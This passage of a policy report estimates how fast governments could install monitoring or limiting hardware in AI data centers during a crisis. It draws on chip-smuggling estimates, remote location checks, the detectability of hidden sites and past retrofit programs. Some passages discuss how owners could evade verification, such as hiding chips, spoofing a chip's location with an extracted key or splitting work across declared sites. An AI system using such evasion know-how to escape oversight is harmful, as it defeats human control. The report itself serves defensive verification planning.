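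At the IAEA's pace, 300 inspectors would need about 13 months for the first round, or four months if each spent 150 days a year in the field. Small rooms would add a lot of work for little computing power. Sending two inspectors for a day to each of the 5,600 two-rack rooms in the earlier example would take another 11,200 inspector-days and cover 1 percent of the world total.

Inspectors can start quickly if they have been recruited beforehand. UN weapons inspectors returned to Iraq on November 27, 2002, 19 days after the Security Council demanded it, but their organization had been recruiting and training for more than two years. They visited 411 sites in less than four months. At that rate, 750 sites would take about 200 days, though many of the visits to Iraqi sites were probably shorter than five days.

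### Chips that have already gone missing

Smuggling into China gives some idea of how many AI chips can be missing from a government's records. Since October 2022, American export controls have required companies to get a license to sell the most advanced chips to China, but smugglers have supplied many without one.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) makes a broader estimate, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025 and a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power at the time and a third of China's. By comparison, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases from foreign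 companies at just over 460,000.

Epoch AI estimated the smuggling total in two ways. First, it added up the chips that indictments and press reports describe as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false reports and undetected smuggling. Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the 282,000, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each might sell. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents.

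The agreement between the two methods is less reassuring than it looks, because much of the second method's model comes from CNAS and the first depends on a guess that between 10 and 80 percent of diverted computing power is detected. The median guess, 25 percent, is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If it is right, a fine would have to be more than four times the profit from cheating to make cheating unprofitable on average, and a government that hides its own chips wouldn't face a fine.

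Inspectors could compare sales records with the number of chips found at data centers. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. This comparison revealed a possible gap of 50,000 chips, but not where they were.

A government may be able to find chips that were smuggled into its country. Selling them is legal in China, so many may be in ordinary data centers that Beijing could easily list. Intelligence agencies may also find a site whose chips can no longer be traced through trade records. Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) relays a report that the United States believed the Chinese company DeepSeek had a data center full of Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia, but wasn't sure how the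 company had obtained them.

### Checking a chip's location remotely

A chip could also report its own location. Servers in known places send it a message, and it signs the reply with a secret key that identifies it. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. Several servers can narrow the location down to a region, but not to a building.

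Anyone who extracted a chip's key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so Scher and Thiergart think location checks probably need better chip security. A chip that doesn't reply may only be broken or switched off, but inspectors would at least know which chip to look for.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips within six months of becoming law. That month, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance to help companies recognize diversion schemes. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built software that could show which country a chip was in, but the software is optional, so it is of little use against an owner who wants to hide chips.

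Enforcement was still weak in mid-2026. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another think tank, reports that new Commerce Department guidance let firms that had bought chips without a license keep running them until further notice (FDD, 2026). The guidance didn't require chipmakers to check more carefully where their products end up.

### How much computing power could be hidden

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that a developer might hide 5 percent of its computing power. It also says that intelligence agencies have historically counted covert assets, such as tanks and warheads, with a median error of 15 percent. Neither number is solid evidence, because the 5 percent is only an example and the post names no study for the 15 percent.

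Even if the second figure is right, it means only that half of the counts were wrong by more than 15 percent, in either direction, not that 15 percent of the assets were hidden. With errors that large, an outside count couldn't show whether a country had hidden 5 percent of its chips. The post's author expects chips to be easier to count than missiles, but still thinks it would be hard to know whether China had diverted 5 percent.

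Intelligence agencies have a mixed record of estimating other countries' weapons. From 1957 to 1961, American intelligence overestimated the Soviet Union's ability to build intercontinental missiles. British analysts with much the same raw information did better on those missiles but poorly on shorter-range ones. A scholar writing in Good Authority found that Western agencies had a "remarkably good record" of tracking the spread of nuclear weapons technology, but knowing that a country has a program is different from counting what it has built. CIA's *Accuracy of Intel Estimates* notes that many estimates can never be scored for accuracy, so any average error depends on which ones someone chose to include.

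The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a more detailed estimate as part of Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly monitor nearly all AI chips. The group estimates that if China started a year before the agreement, it could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This range, quoted in a reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, is an 80 percent interval. The group says its members had different intuitions and that it still has "substantial uncertainty".

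Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the scenario, says the two countries could track 98.5 percent of existing chips. It then applies that figure to China's chips alone, which is probably too optimistic. If China has 10.8 percent of the world's AI computing power, as Visuals for Humans' map of clusters suggests, then 1.4 percent of the world total is about 13 percent of China's share.

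Koopmanschap and Barten use ownership records. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The next table converts all these figures to the same unit, applying the two estimates given as percentages to 36 million H100-equivalents.

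| Estimate | H100-equivalents | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 36,000 to 500,000 | possible Chinese diversion |
| 5 percent of China's total | about 190,000 | an example, not a measurement |
| Epoch AI | 660,000 | chips smuggled to China through 2025, hidden or not |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | about 1 million | chips with no traceable owner |

A planner could start by assuming that 1 percent of the world total, or 360,000 H100-equivalents, was missed, then test the plan at 0.1 and 5 percent. The 1 percent figure is within the AI Futures Project's range, which is the only one of these estimates that models deliberate hiding.

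### Can hidden sites be found?

Large data centers should be detectable mainly because of the heat they produce. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a fairly small building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that software for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four below that size. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide. That is probably an undercount, but it suggests there are few enough for inspectors to visit them all.

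Smaller sites are harder to find because they look more like ordinary commercial buildings and because other industries also use a lot of power around the clock. Deliberate hiding makes the search even harder. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They also warn that their 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find sites smaller than that.

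Public maps such as Epoch AI's leave out many smaller sites, so they can't replace a search. Researchers have also hardly studied some possible locations. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says nobody had seriously investigated whether inspectors could detect AI data centers under the sea.

For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the memory those chips use, so inspectors could watch the whole supply. If that worked, they would only have to search for chips sold before the tracking began.

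People who work at a hidden site may also reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work, partly because they need little preparation. Their success depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal those people are. As a rough estimate, if each person has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting the site in a given year, the sampling formula gives an 87 percent chance that at least one of 200 people will report it, and an 18 percent chance if only 20 people know. A government would choose loyal staff, so the real chances could be much lower.

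A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would therefore be hard to keep secret for years, though one with a few thousand might stay hidden indefinitely. Those enforcing a crisis order may not have years to find either.

### When a small gap matters

If the aim is to slow AI development overall, changing 95 percent of the world's racks may be enough. But the other 5 percent would hold 1.8 million H100-equivalents, more than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest site in the world. These chips would be hard to use for one large project if they were spread over thousands of rooms, but they could train a very powerful model if they were all in one place.

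The smallest hidden site that could do harm depends on what the order is meant to prevent. The draft MIRI treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations. If each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a hidden site with 10,000 of them would pass that limit in about three days. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10^27 operations. The same site would need eight years to reach that limit, and a site ten times as large would need less than ten months.

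According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a project with the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because AI progress depends heavily on computing power. But the scenario also strictly limits research into better training methods. Such methods could spread to a hidden project and let it do more with the same chips. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the group says hidden projects are much more worrying if the agreement starts when AI is already rapidly improving itself.

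A hidden site could also achieve more than expected for its size if declared sites secretly did some of its work. For this reason, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests, as one option, that inspectors account for more than 95 percent of the computing at declared sites.

An order meant to prevent harm from a single site therefore needs both a completion percentage and a limit on the size of any unmonitored cluster. If that limit were 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 55 Blackwell racks, a report of 99 percent completion couldn't show that owners had met it, because the missing 1 percent could contain 36 clusters of that size.

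## Putting the timetable together: worked estimates for four kinds of change

A planner now has a count of the racks, a range of decision times, an installation rate and an allowance for undeclared racks. Combining these gives a date that is probably too early, because planners usually underestimate how long work will take. The planner can use the past programs to correct it.

### The past programs side by side

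The table gives times in months from the binding order or its nearest equivalent, such as the first quarterly report for the Year 2000 repairs and the production ban for chillers. A question mark means no figure is available.

| Program | Units | Site visit | Planned | t50 | t90 | t99 | Main constraint | Gap at first deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000, US agencies | critical systems at 24 agencies | rarely | 22 | 15 | 22 | 24–31 | testing | 8% |
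| US chillers | 65,400 | yes | no deadline | 110 | over 168 | over 168 | owners' willingness | no deadline |
| EU halon systems | ? | yes | 42 | ? | ? | ? | disposal, enforcement | ? |
| German solar systems | 400,000–500,000 | usually | 29 | 25–28 | ? | 77 or less | letters and appointments | 33–46% |
| German wind and other plants | 19,600 | usually | 16 | ? | 45 or less | over 45 | exemptions, paperwork | ? |
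| British generators | over 11,000 sites | usually | 33 | ? | ? | ? | owners who didn't reply | ? |
| Oahu microinverters | 800,000 | no | no deadline | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day | agreeing on settings | no deadline |
| Texas power plants | 324 inspected | yes | 1.3 | ? | ? | 3 or less | short notice | about 1% |
| US Huawei and ZTE removal | 126 applications | yes | 24 | over 47 | over 47 | over 47 | money, then parts | over 70% |
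| BT network core | one operator | yes | 15 | ? | ? | 15 or less | building a replacement | 1% |
| US 800 MHz radios | over 2,000 license holders | yes | 36 | ? | ? | 190 or less | fixed sequence of moves | ? |
| Cockpit doors | over 10,000 planes | yes | 15 | ? | 15 or less | 15 or less | design approval | near 0 |
| US train control | 57,536 route miles | yes | 86 | 109 | 130 | 142 | linking railroads' systems | over 80% |

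The German solar gap is an estimate that assumes installers kept up their pace of 17,000 systems a month until the deadline.

All but the last two programs come from computing, ozone protection, power grids and telephone networks. Those fields might be unusually slow or fast, so the last two rows cover airlines, which are known for replacing their cockpit doors quickly, and railroads, which are known for installing train control slowly.

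### Cockpit doors: 15 months

After the hijackings of September 11, 2001, American airlines strengthened their cockpit doors in two rounds. In the first, they added steel bars and locks. Regulators waived the usual approvals because they thought hijackers were a greater risk than a door that might not work properly if the cabin lost pressure. Isidore (2001), in *United, Northwest fix doors*, reported that United finished 611 doors in just over two weeks. The major airlines fitted 4,000 planes in 32 days, according to FreightWaves' *FAA SETS STANDARDS FOR COCKPIT DOORS ON CARGO PLANES*.

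The second round required new bulletproof doors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published the standard on January 15, 2002, and set a deadline of April 9, 2003. On the deadline, it announced that more than 10,000 planes, including foreign planes that flew to the United States, had the new doors. Breaking Travel News' *Airlines Meet FAA's Door Deadline* gives the text of the announcement.

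Installation took little of this time. Each Boeing door needed about 14 hours of work, according to Fox News' *Government Steps Up Pressure to Meet Cockpit Door Deadline*. At that rate, 10,000 doors would have taken 140,000 hours, the same total as in the earlier example for the Abilene campus alone. Ten thousand technicians could have done that work in under three days.

Design took far longer. A door had to stop bullets, let pilots escape and let air through if the cabin suddenly lost pressure. CBS News' *Bulletproof Doors On The Runway* reports that Boeing had to start with basic research on materials, and that it and its supplier designed 31 versions of the door for 18 aircraft models. In mid-2002, only about half of the American fleet had an approved design, according to Business Travel News' *FAA Pushes For Bulletproof Cockpit Door Deadline*. The FAA didn't know how many doors airlines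 had installed by then, so t50 is missing.

The work finished cleanly partly because of exceptions. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Flightcrew Compartment Access and Door Designs* (2003) let airlines use some doors without final approval until July 31 if the doors had passed the strength tests. Congress had also blocked enforcement on cargo planes. The agency's *Flightdeck Security on Large Cargo Airplanes* (2003) later let cargo operators choose between new doors and approved security procedures.

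Some of the work also had to be redone. The Los Angeles Times' *New Doors Causing Cockpit Problems* describes a panel that popped out of a new door in flight and injured the captain. The FAA then ordered repairs to 2,089 planes worldwide with the same design, about a fifth of the planes in the program. This is close to the 25 percent of repeated work assumed in the installation formula.

### Positive train control: 12 years

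Positive train control stops a train automatically if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. In October 2008, a month after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, Congress required railroads to install it by the end of 2015.

| Date | Months after the law | Route miles with train control |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 98 | 16% of freight |
| September 2017 | 107 | 45% of freight |
| December 2017 | 110 | 56% of freight, 24% of passenger |
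| December 2018 | 122 | 83% of freight, 30% of passenger |
| June 2019 | 128 | 87% of all |
| December 2019 | 134 | 96.3% of all |
| September 2020 | 143 | 99.6% of all |
| December 2020 | 146 | 100% |

The figures through 2017 come from Mass Transit's *FRA Takes Proactive Approach to Help Railroads Meet Congressional PTC Requirement* (2018), and the later ones come from the railroads' regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020). Figures from December 2019 onward include lines where railroads were still running trains under test conditions. The completion times in the comparison table assume steady progress between the dates of these figures.

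GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) explains much of the delay. The system had more than 20 major components, many of them first-generation products, and few suppliers. Railroads also run trains on each other's tracks, so one company's locomotives had to work with another's signals. A large freight railroad told GAO it had to work out with 260 other operators whether they needed the equipment.

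Railroads had installed all the hardware by the end of 2018, but they took another two years to get all of it working. *Next Steps for Positive Train Control Implementation* (Batory, 2019), by the head of the regulator, reports that only 17 percent of the railroads sharing another railroad's track had a compatible, working system in March 2019. An AI monitoring device that has to exchange data with other owners' devices could face the same delay. A device that works alone, as a cockpit door does, should avoid it.

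### An allowance for delay

Nine programs in the comparison table had a deadline and some record of progress against it. Four of them (Y2K, BT, Texas and the cockpit doors) reached 90 percent at about the planned time or earlier. Train control took 1.5 times as long as planned. Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment had already taken about twice as long as planned by June 2026 and was unfinished. The two German programs and the radio retuning also ran late, but their records show only that they took at most 2.7, 2.8 and 5.3 times as long as planned, respectively.

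The middle program therefore has a multiplier of about 1.5, which the central estimates below apply to the time for making and installing parts. The low estimates use no multiplier. The high estimates also use 1.5, because their starting durations are already pessimistic and a larger multiplier would count the same delays twice.

The estimates below also add time for the last racks, equal to 25 percent of the installation time in the low case, 50 percent in the central case and 100 percent in the high case. Federal agencies needed two to nine months to get from 90 to 99 percent of their Y2K repairs, after 22 months of work. Railroads needed 12 months, after a little under three years of rapid activation.

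### Months for each stage

Each cell gives low, central and high values in months, before any adjustment. The values for each stage are assumptions based on the preceding sections, and readers can replace them.

| Stage | Cables or power | Taps and limiters | Security processors | New chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Specify | 0.25 / 1 / 2 | 1 / 3 / 6 | 2 / 4 / 9 | 3 / 6 / 12 |
| 2. Count | 0.5 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 / 6 | 1 / 3 / 6 | 1 / 3 / 6 |
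| 3. Obtain the order | 0.25 / 1 / 6 | 1 / 4 / 12 | 1 / 4 / 12 | 1 / 4 / 12 |
| 4. Make and test, up to the first batch | 0 / 0.5 / 2 | 5 / 9 / 15 | 12 / 24 / 60 | 24 / 30 / 60 |
| 5. Install in 90% of racks | 0.5 / 1 / 2 | 2 / 5 / 10 | 6 / 12 / 24 | 12 / 18 / 36 |
| 6. Finish checking | 0.25 / 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 / 6 | 1 / 2 / 6 | 1 / 2 / 6 |
| Critical path as planned | 1.25 / 4 / 12 | 9 / 19 / 37 | 21 / 42 / 99 | 40 / 56 / 114 |
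| Critical path with the 1.5 multiplier | 1.25 / 4.5 / 13 | 9 / 26 / 50 | 21 / 60 / 141 | 40 / 80 / 162 |

Counting and specification both start on the first day of the crisis. Once the specification exists, officials draft the order while engineers develop the parts. Governments pay for the first batch without waiting for the order to take effect. Installation starts when the count, the order and the first batch are all ready. Inspectors check racks during installation, so stage 6 covers only the time they need after technicians reach 90 percent.

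The central estimate of the critical path for taps and limiters is therefore 26 months: 3 for specification, 13.5 for making and testing, 7.5 for installation and 2 for checking. The invented timetable at the start of this reference was 17 months long for a similar device, with no allowance for delay.

The installation times rest on different limits:

- For cables, 5,000 technicians who already work at the sites spend two hours on each of 375,000 racks and repeat a quarter of the work, which takes about a month. The low case switches off whole sites instead.
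- For limiters, one device serves a pod of 128 chips, so 18 million chips need about 140,000. A factory making 1,000 a day would take nearly five months.
- For security processors, the range follows the published estimates of one to two years for retrofitting, with a faster low case for a simple device.
- For new chips, factories would need about 12 months at the current rate of sales to replace 90 percent of the installed computing power. The central case assumes that secure chips make up two-thirds of that output, and the high case one-third.

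All four timetables also assume that the number of installed machines stops growing, or that new machines arrive with the change already made. This is reasonable for cables but doubtful for security processors, which in the central case aren't ready until month 40. If the number of racks doubled by then and the workforce didn't, installing the processors would take 18 months longer.

### Completion times

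The estimates in the next table are this report's own. Cooperating countries are those that issue and enforce the order at the same time. The estimates assume that these countries include the United States and China and hold 88 percent of the world's racks, a figure taken from the two countries' share of computing power on the map by Visuals for Humans.

Other countries follow after 7 months in the low case and 15 months in the central case, and never follow in the high case. Seven months is the gap between the American deadline for cockpit doors and the worldwide one, and 15 months is how long the Montreal Protocol took to enter into force. Owners hide 0.1, 1 and 5 percent of the world's racks in the low, central and high cases. The rows for cooperating countries leave out hidden racks, which a later calculation adds.

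All times are in months after the cooperating countries issue their order, again given as low, central and high estimates. "Never" means that the share cannot be reached under these assumptions.

| Change | Where | t50 | t90 | t99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cables or power | cooperating countries | 0.3 / 0.8 / 1.7 | 0.5 / 1.5 / 3 | 0.6 / 2.3 / 6 |
| | world | 0.3 / 1 / 2 | 7 / 15 / never | 8 / never / never |
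| Taps and limiters | cooperating countries | 5 / 14 / 19 | 6 / 17 / 26 | 7 / 21 / 41 |
| | world | 5 / 14 / 20 | 11 / 27 / never | 13 / never / never |
| Security processors | cooperating countries | 14 / 42 / 98 | 17 / 50 / 114 | 19 / 59 / 150 |
| | world | 15 / 43 / 102 | 20 / 57 / never | 24 / never / never |
| New chips | cooperating countries | 30 / 56 / 108 | 35 / 68 / 132 | 38 / 82 / 186 |
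| | world | 31 / 58 / 114 | 37 / 75 / never | 43 / never / never |

The order comes 0.5, 2 or 8 months into the crisis for cables; 2, 7 or 18 months for taps and limiters; 3, 8 or 21 months for security processors; and 4, 10 or 24 months for new chips.

The low column assumes that everything goes well and the high column that everything goes badly. The range between them is therefore not a confidence interval, and most real programs should fall well inside it.

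Cooperation has almost no effect on the world's t50, because the United States and China have most of the racks, but it largely determines the world's t90. In the central case, cooperating countries disconnect 90 percent of their racks in six weeks, while the world needs 15 months, nearly all of it spent waiting for other governments. The world cannot reach t99 in the central case because owners have hidden 1 percent of racks, so technicians would have to change every rack that isn't hidden.

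If every AI chip lasts five years, 90 percent of those now in service will be gone after 59 months, but replacing them with secure ones would take 68 months in the central estimate. In practice, an order to switch to secure chips would mean a ban on selling ordinary chips, followed by a long shortage.

### Comparison with published lead times

| Change | Central estimate, from the start of the crisis to 90% changed and checked | Published lead time |
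|---|---|---|
| Cables or power | 4.5 months | under 1 year |
| Taps and limiters | 26 months | under 2 years for limiters |
| Security processors | 5 years | 1–3, 2–5 or 3–7 years |
| New chips | 6.7 years | 2–5 years to become a large share |

The estimates for cables and security processors are within the published ranges, but those for limiters and new chips are longer. For limiters, most of the difference comes from the multiplier, since the path takes 19 months without it. For new chips, part of the difference comes from counting until 90 percent of the old chips are gone. Half would be gone after 5.5 years, which is not far outside the published range.

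*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is the closest published match for taps. It concludes that states can't yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could within a few years of serious effort. The scheme needs simple monitoring hardware in data centers and a facility that both sides trust to check samples. The paper's summary table allows five years, which is long enough for the 26 months estimated here and for building the trusted facility. The timetables here don't include that construction.

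*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also allows under a year for a registry of who owns AI chips and where they are. This report's central estimate for a first count is three months. A registry that owners have to keep current would take longer, but installation can start without one.

### Changing the assumptions

The central t90 estimate for taps and limiters in cooperating countries is 17 months from the order. The table shows how much this estimate changes when one or two inputs are different.

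| Change to the inputs | t90 (months) |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| Installation takes half as long | 13 |
| Installation takes half as long, and nothing runs late | 8 |
| Owners hide 5% of racks | 19 |
| Owners hide 5% of racks, and installation takes twice as long | 28 |
| Priority for parts cuts stage 4 from 9 months to 5 | 11 |
| Parts arrive a year later | 29 |
| Multiplier of 1 | 10 |
| Multiplier of 3 | 38 |
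| Multiplier of 5.3 | 70 |

AI companies are richer than most of the owners in the past programs and have fewer sites, so they may be able to make changes faster. Among railroads, the largest freight companies were further along than commuter lines. At the end of 2019, they had train control on 98.7 percent of their required lines, compared with 54.7 percent for commuter railroads. Halving the installation time to reflect this shortens the estimate by only four months, because the owners still have to wait for the device. The big railroads also missed the original deadline, so wealth is a weak reason to drop the multiplier altogether.

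Owners may also resist. Airlines that missed the door deadline faced having their planes grounded, while railroads that missed the train control deadline faced fines of up to $25,000 for willfully failing to finish a stretch of track. Congress postponed the railroads' deadline nine weeks before it arrived. Batory reported that railroads had signed 42 percent of their contracts with the main suppliers in 2015 or later, when the original deadline was less than a year away or had already passed. An order that lets inspectors switch off unmodified racks would put data center owners in a position more like the airlines'.

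Outright cheating has less effect on t90 than obstruction does. If owners hide 5 percent of racks, technicians have to change nearly 95 percent of the rest to reach 90 percent overall, which takes two more months. But technicians can't reach 99 percent at all in that case, and if owners hide more than 10 percent, they can't reach 90 percent either.

A crisis could shorten or lengthen these timetables. The FAA approved many door designs within hours of receiving the final documents, and governments could likewise have factories make monitoring devices ahead of other orders. A war or embargo could instead cut off the parts. The estimates of 11 and 29 months cover both possibilities, and the 18-month gap is a good reason to choose parts that factories in several countries make. A parts shortage would affect cable disconnection much less, because the low case requires no parts and the central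 case requires only ordinary ones.

The weakest point is the sample of only nine programs, which are on record partly because governments ran them or auditors worried about them. Quiet successes and abandoned efforts are probably both missing. The two programs from outside the original fields are at 1 and 1.5 times their planned durations, within the range of the others. The original fields therefore don't look obviously unusual, but two cases can't prove much. If AI taps turned out like the 800 MHz retuning, t90 would be almost six years. A planner who can't accept that risk should start with a change that needs no new device.

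### What preparation would save

Governments could do much of this work before any crisis. The next table starts from the central case for taps and limiters and adds one kind of preparation at a time. It shows the number of months from the start of the crisis until technicians have changed 90 percent of racks in cooperating countries.

| Preparation, added in this order | Months to 90% | Months saved |
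|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | |
| Tested designs | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| Stockpiled devices | 7.5 | 5 |
| Drafted orders | 6 | 1.5 |
| A current register of sites | 4 | 2 |
| Trained crews | 3 | 1 |

With a tested design, specification takes half a month instead of three months, and the first batch takes 4.5 months to produce instead of 13.5 months to develop and produce. With a full stockpile, installation doesn't have to wait for the factory, so only labor and the limit on downtime slow it. Issuing an order that is already drafted takes half a month, as does confirming a register that is up to date. If crews are already trained, the estimate needs no allowance for late installation.

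The savings depend on the sequence of steps, and tested designs are the only item on the list that saves much time on its own. A government that only drafted the order would save no time on taps, because the order could not be carried out until a device was ready. A register of sites alone would save no time for the same reason.

The paperwork matters more for cables. Together, a tested procedure, a drafted order and an up-to-date register would cut the central estimate for reaching 90 percent from 3.5 months to 2, and the high estimate from 11 months to 3.5.

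Having a tested design ready would speed up security processors the most. If factories then needed nine months to deliver the first batch, installation could start in month 9.5 instead of month 40. Scher and Thiergart rate the main design as "medium" in difficulty, which they define as innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. They also allow two to five years for the design, so it may take more work than that rating implies. Even several times that effort would cost little compared with what companies are spending on AI chips and data centers.

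Preparation also has to go beyond recommendations. Before September 2001, regulators were already working on stronger international security standards for aircraft, and that work helped the FAA publish its door standard four months after the attacks. American accident investigators had recommended train control since 1969, but when Congress required it in 2008, nobody had designed or tested the components for use in train control.

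A stockpile can also become obsolete, because limiters built for today's racks may not fit the next generation. Governments would have to retest the design on each new rack model and replace part of the stock. They could keep the cost down by storing the components that take a long time to get, such as programmable chips, and delaying final assembly until they know which racks the order will cover.
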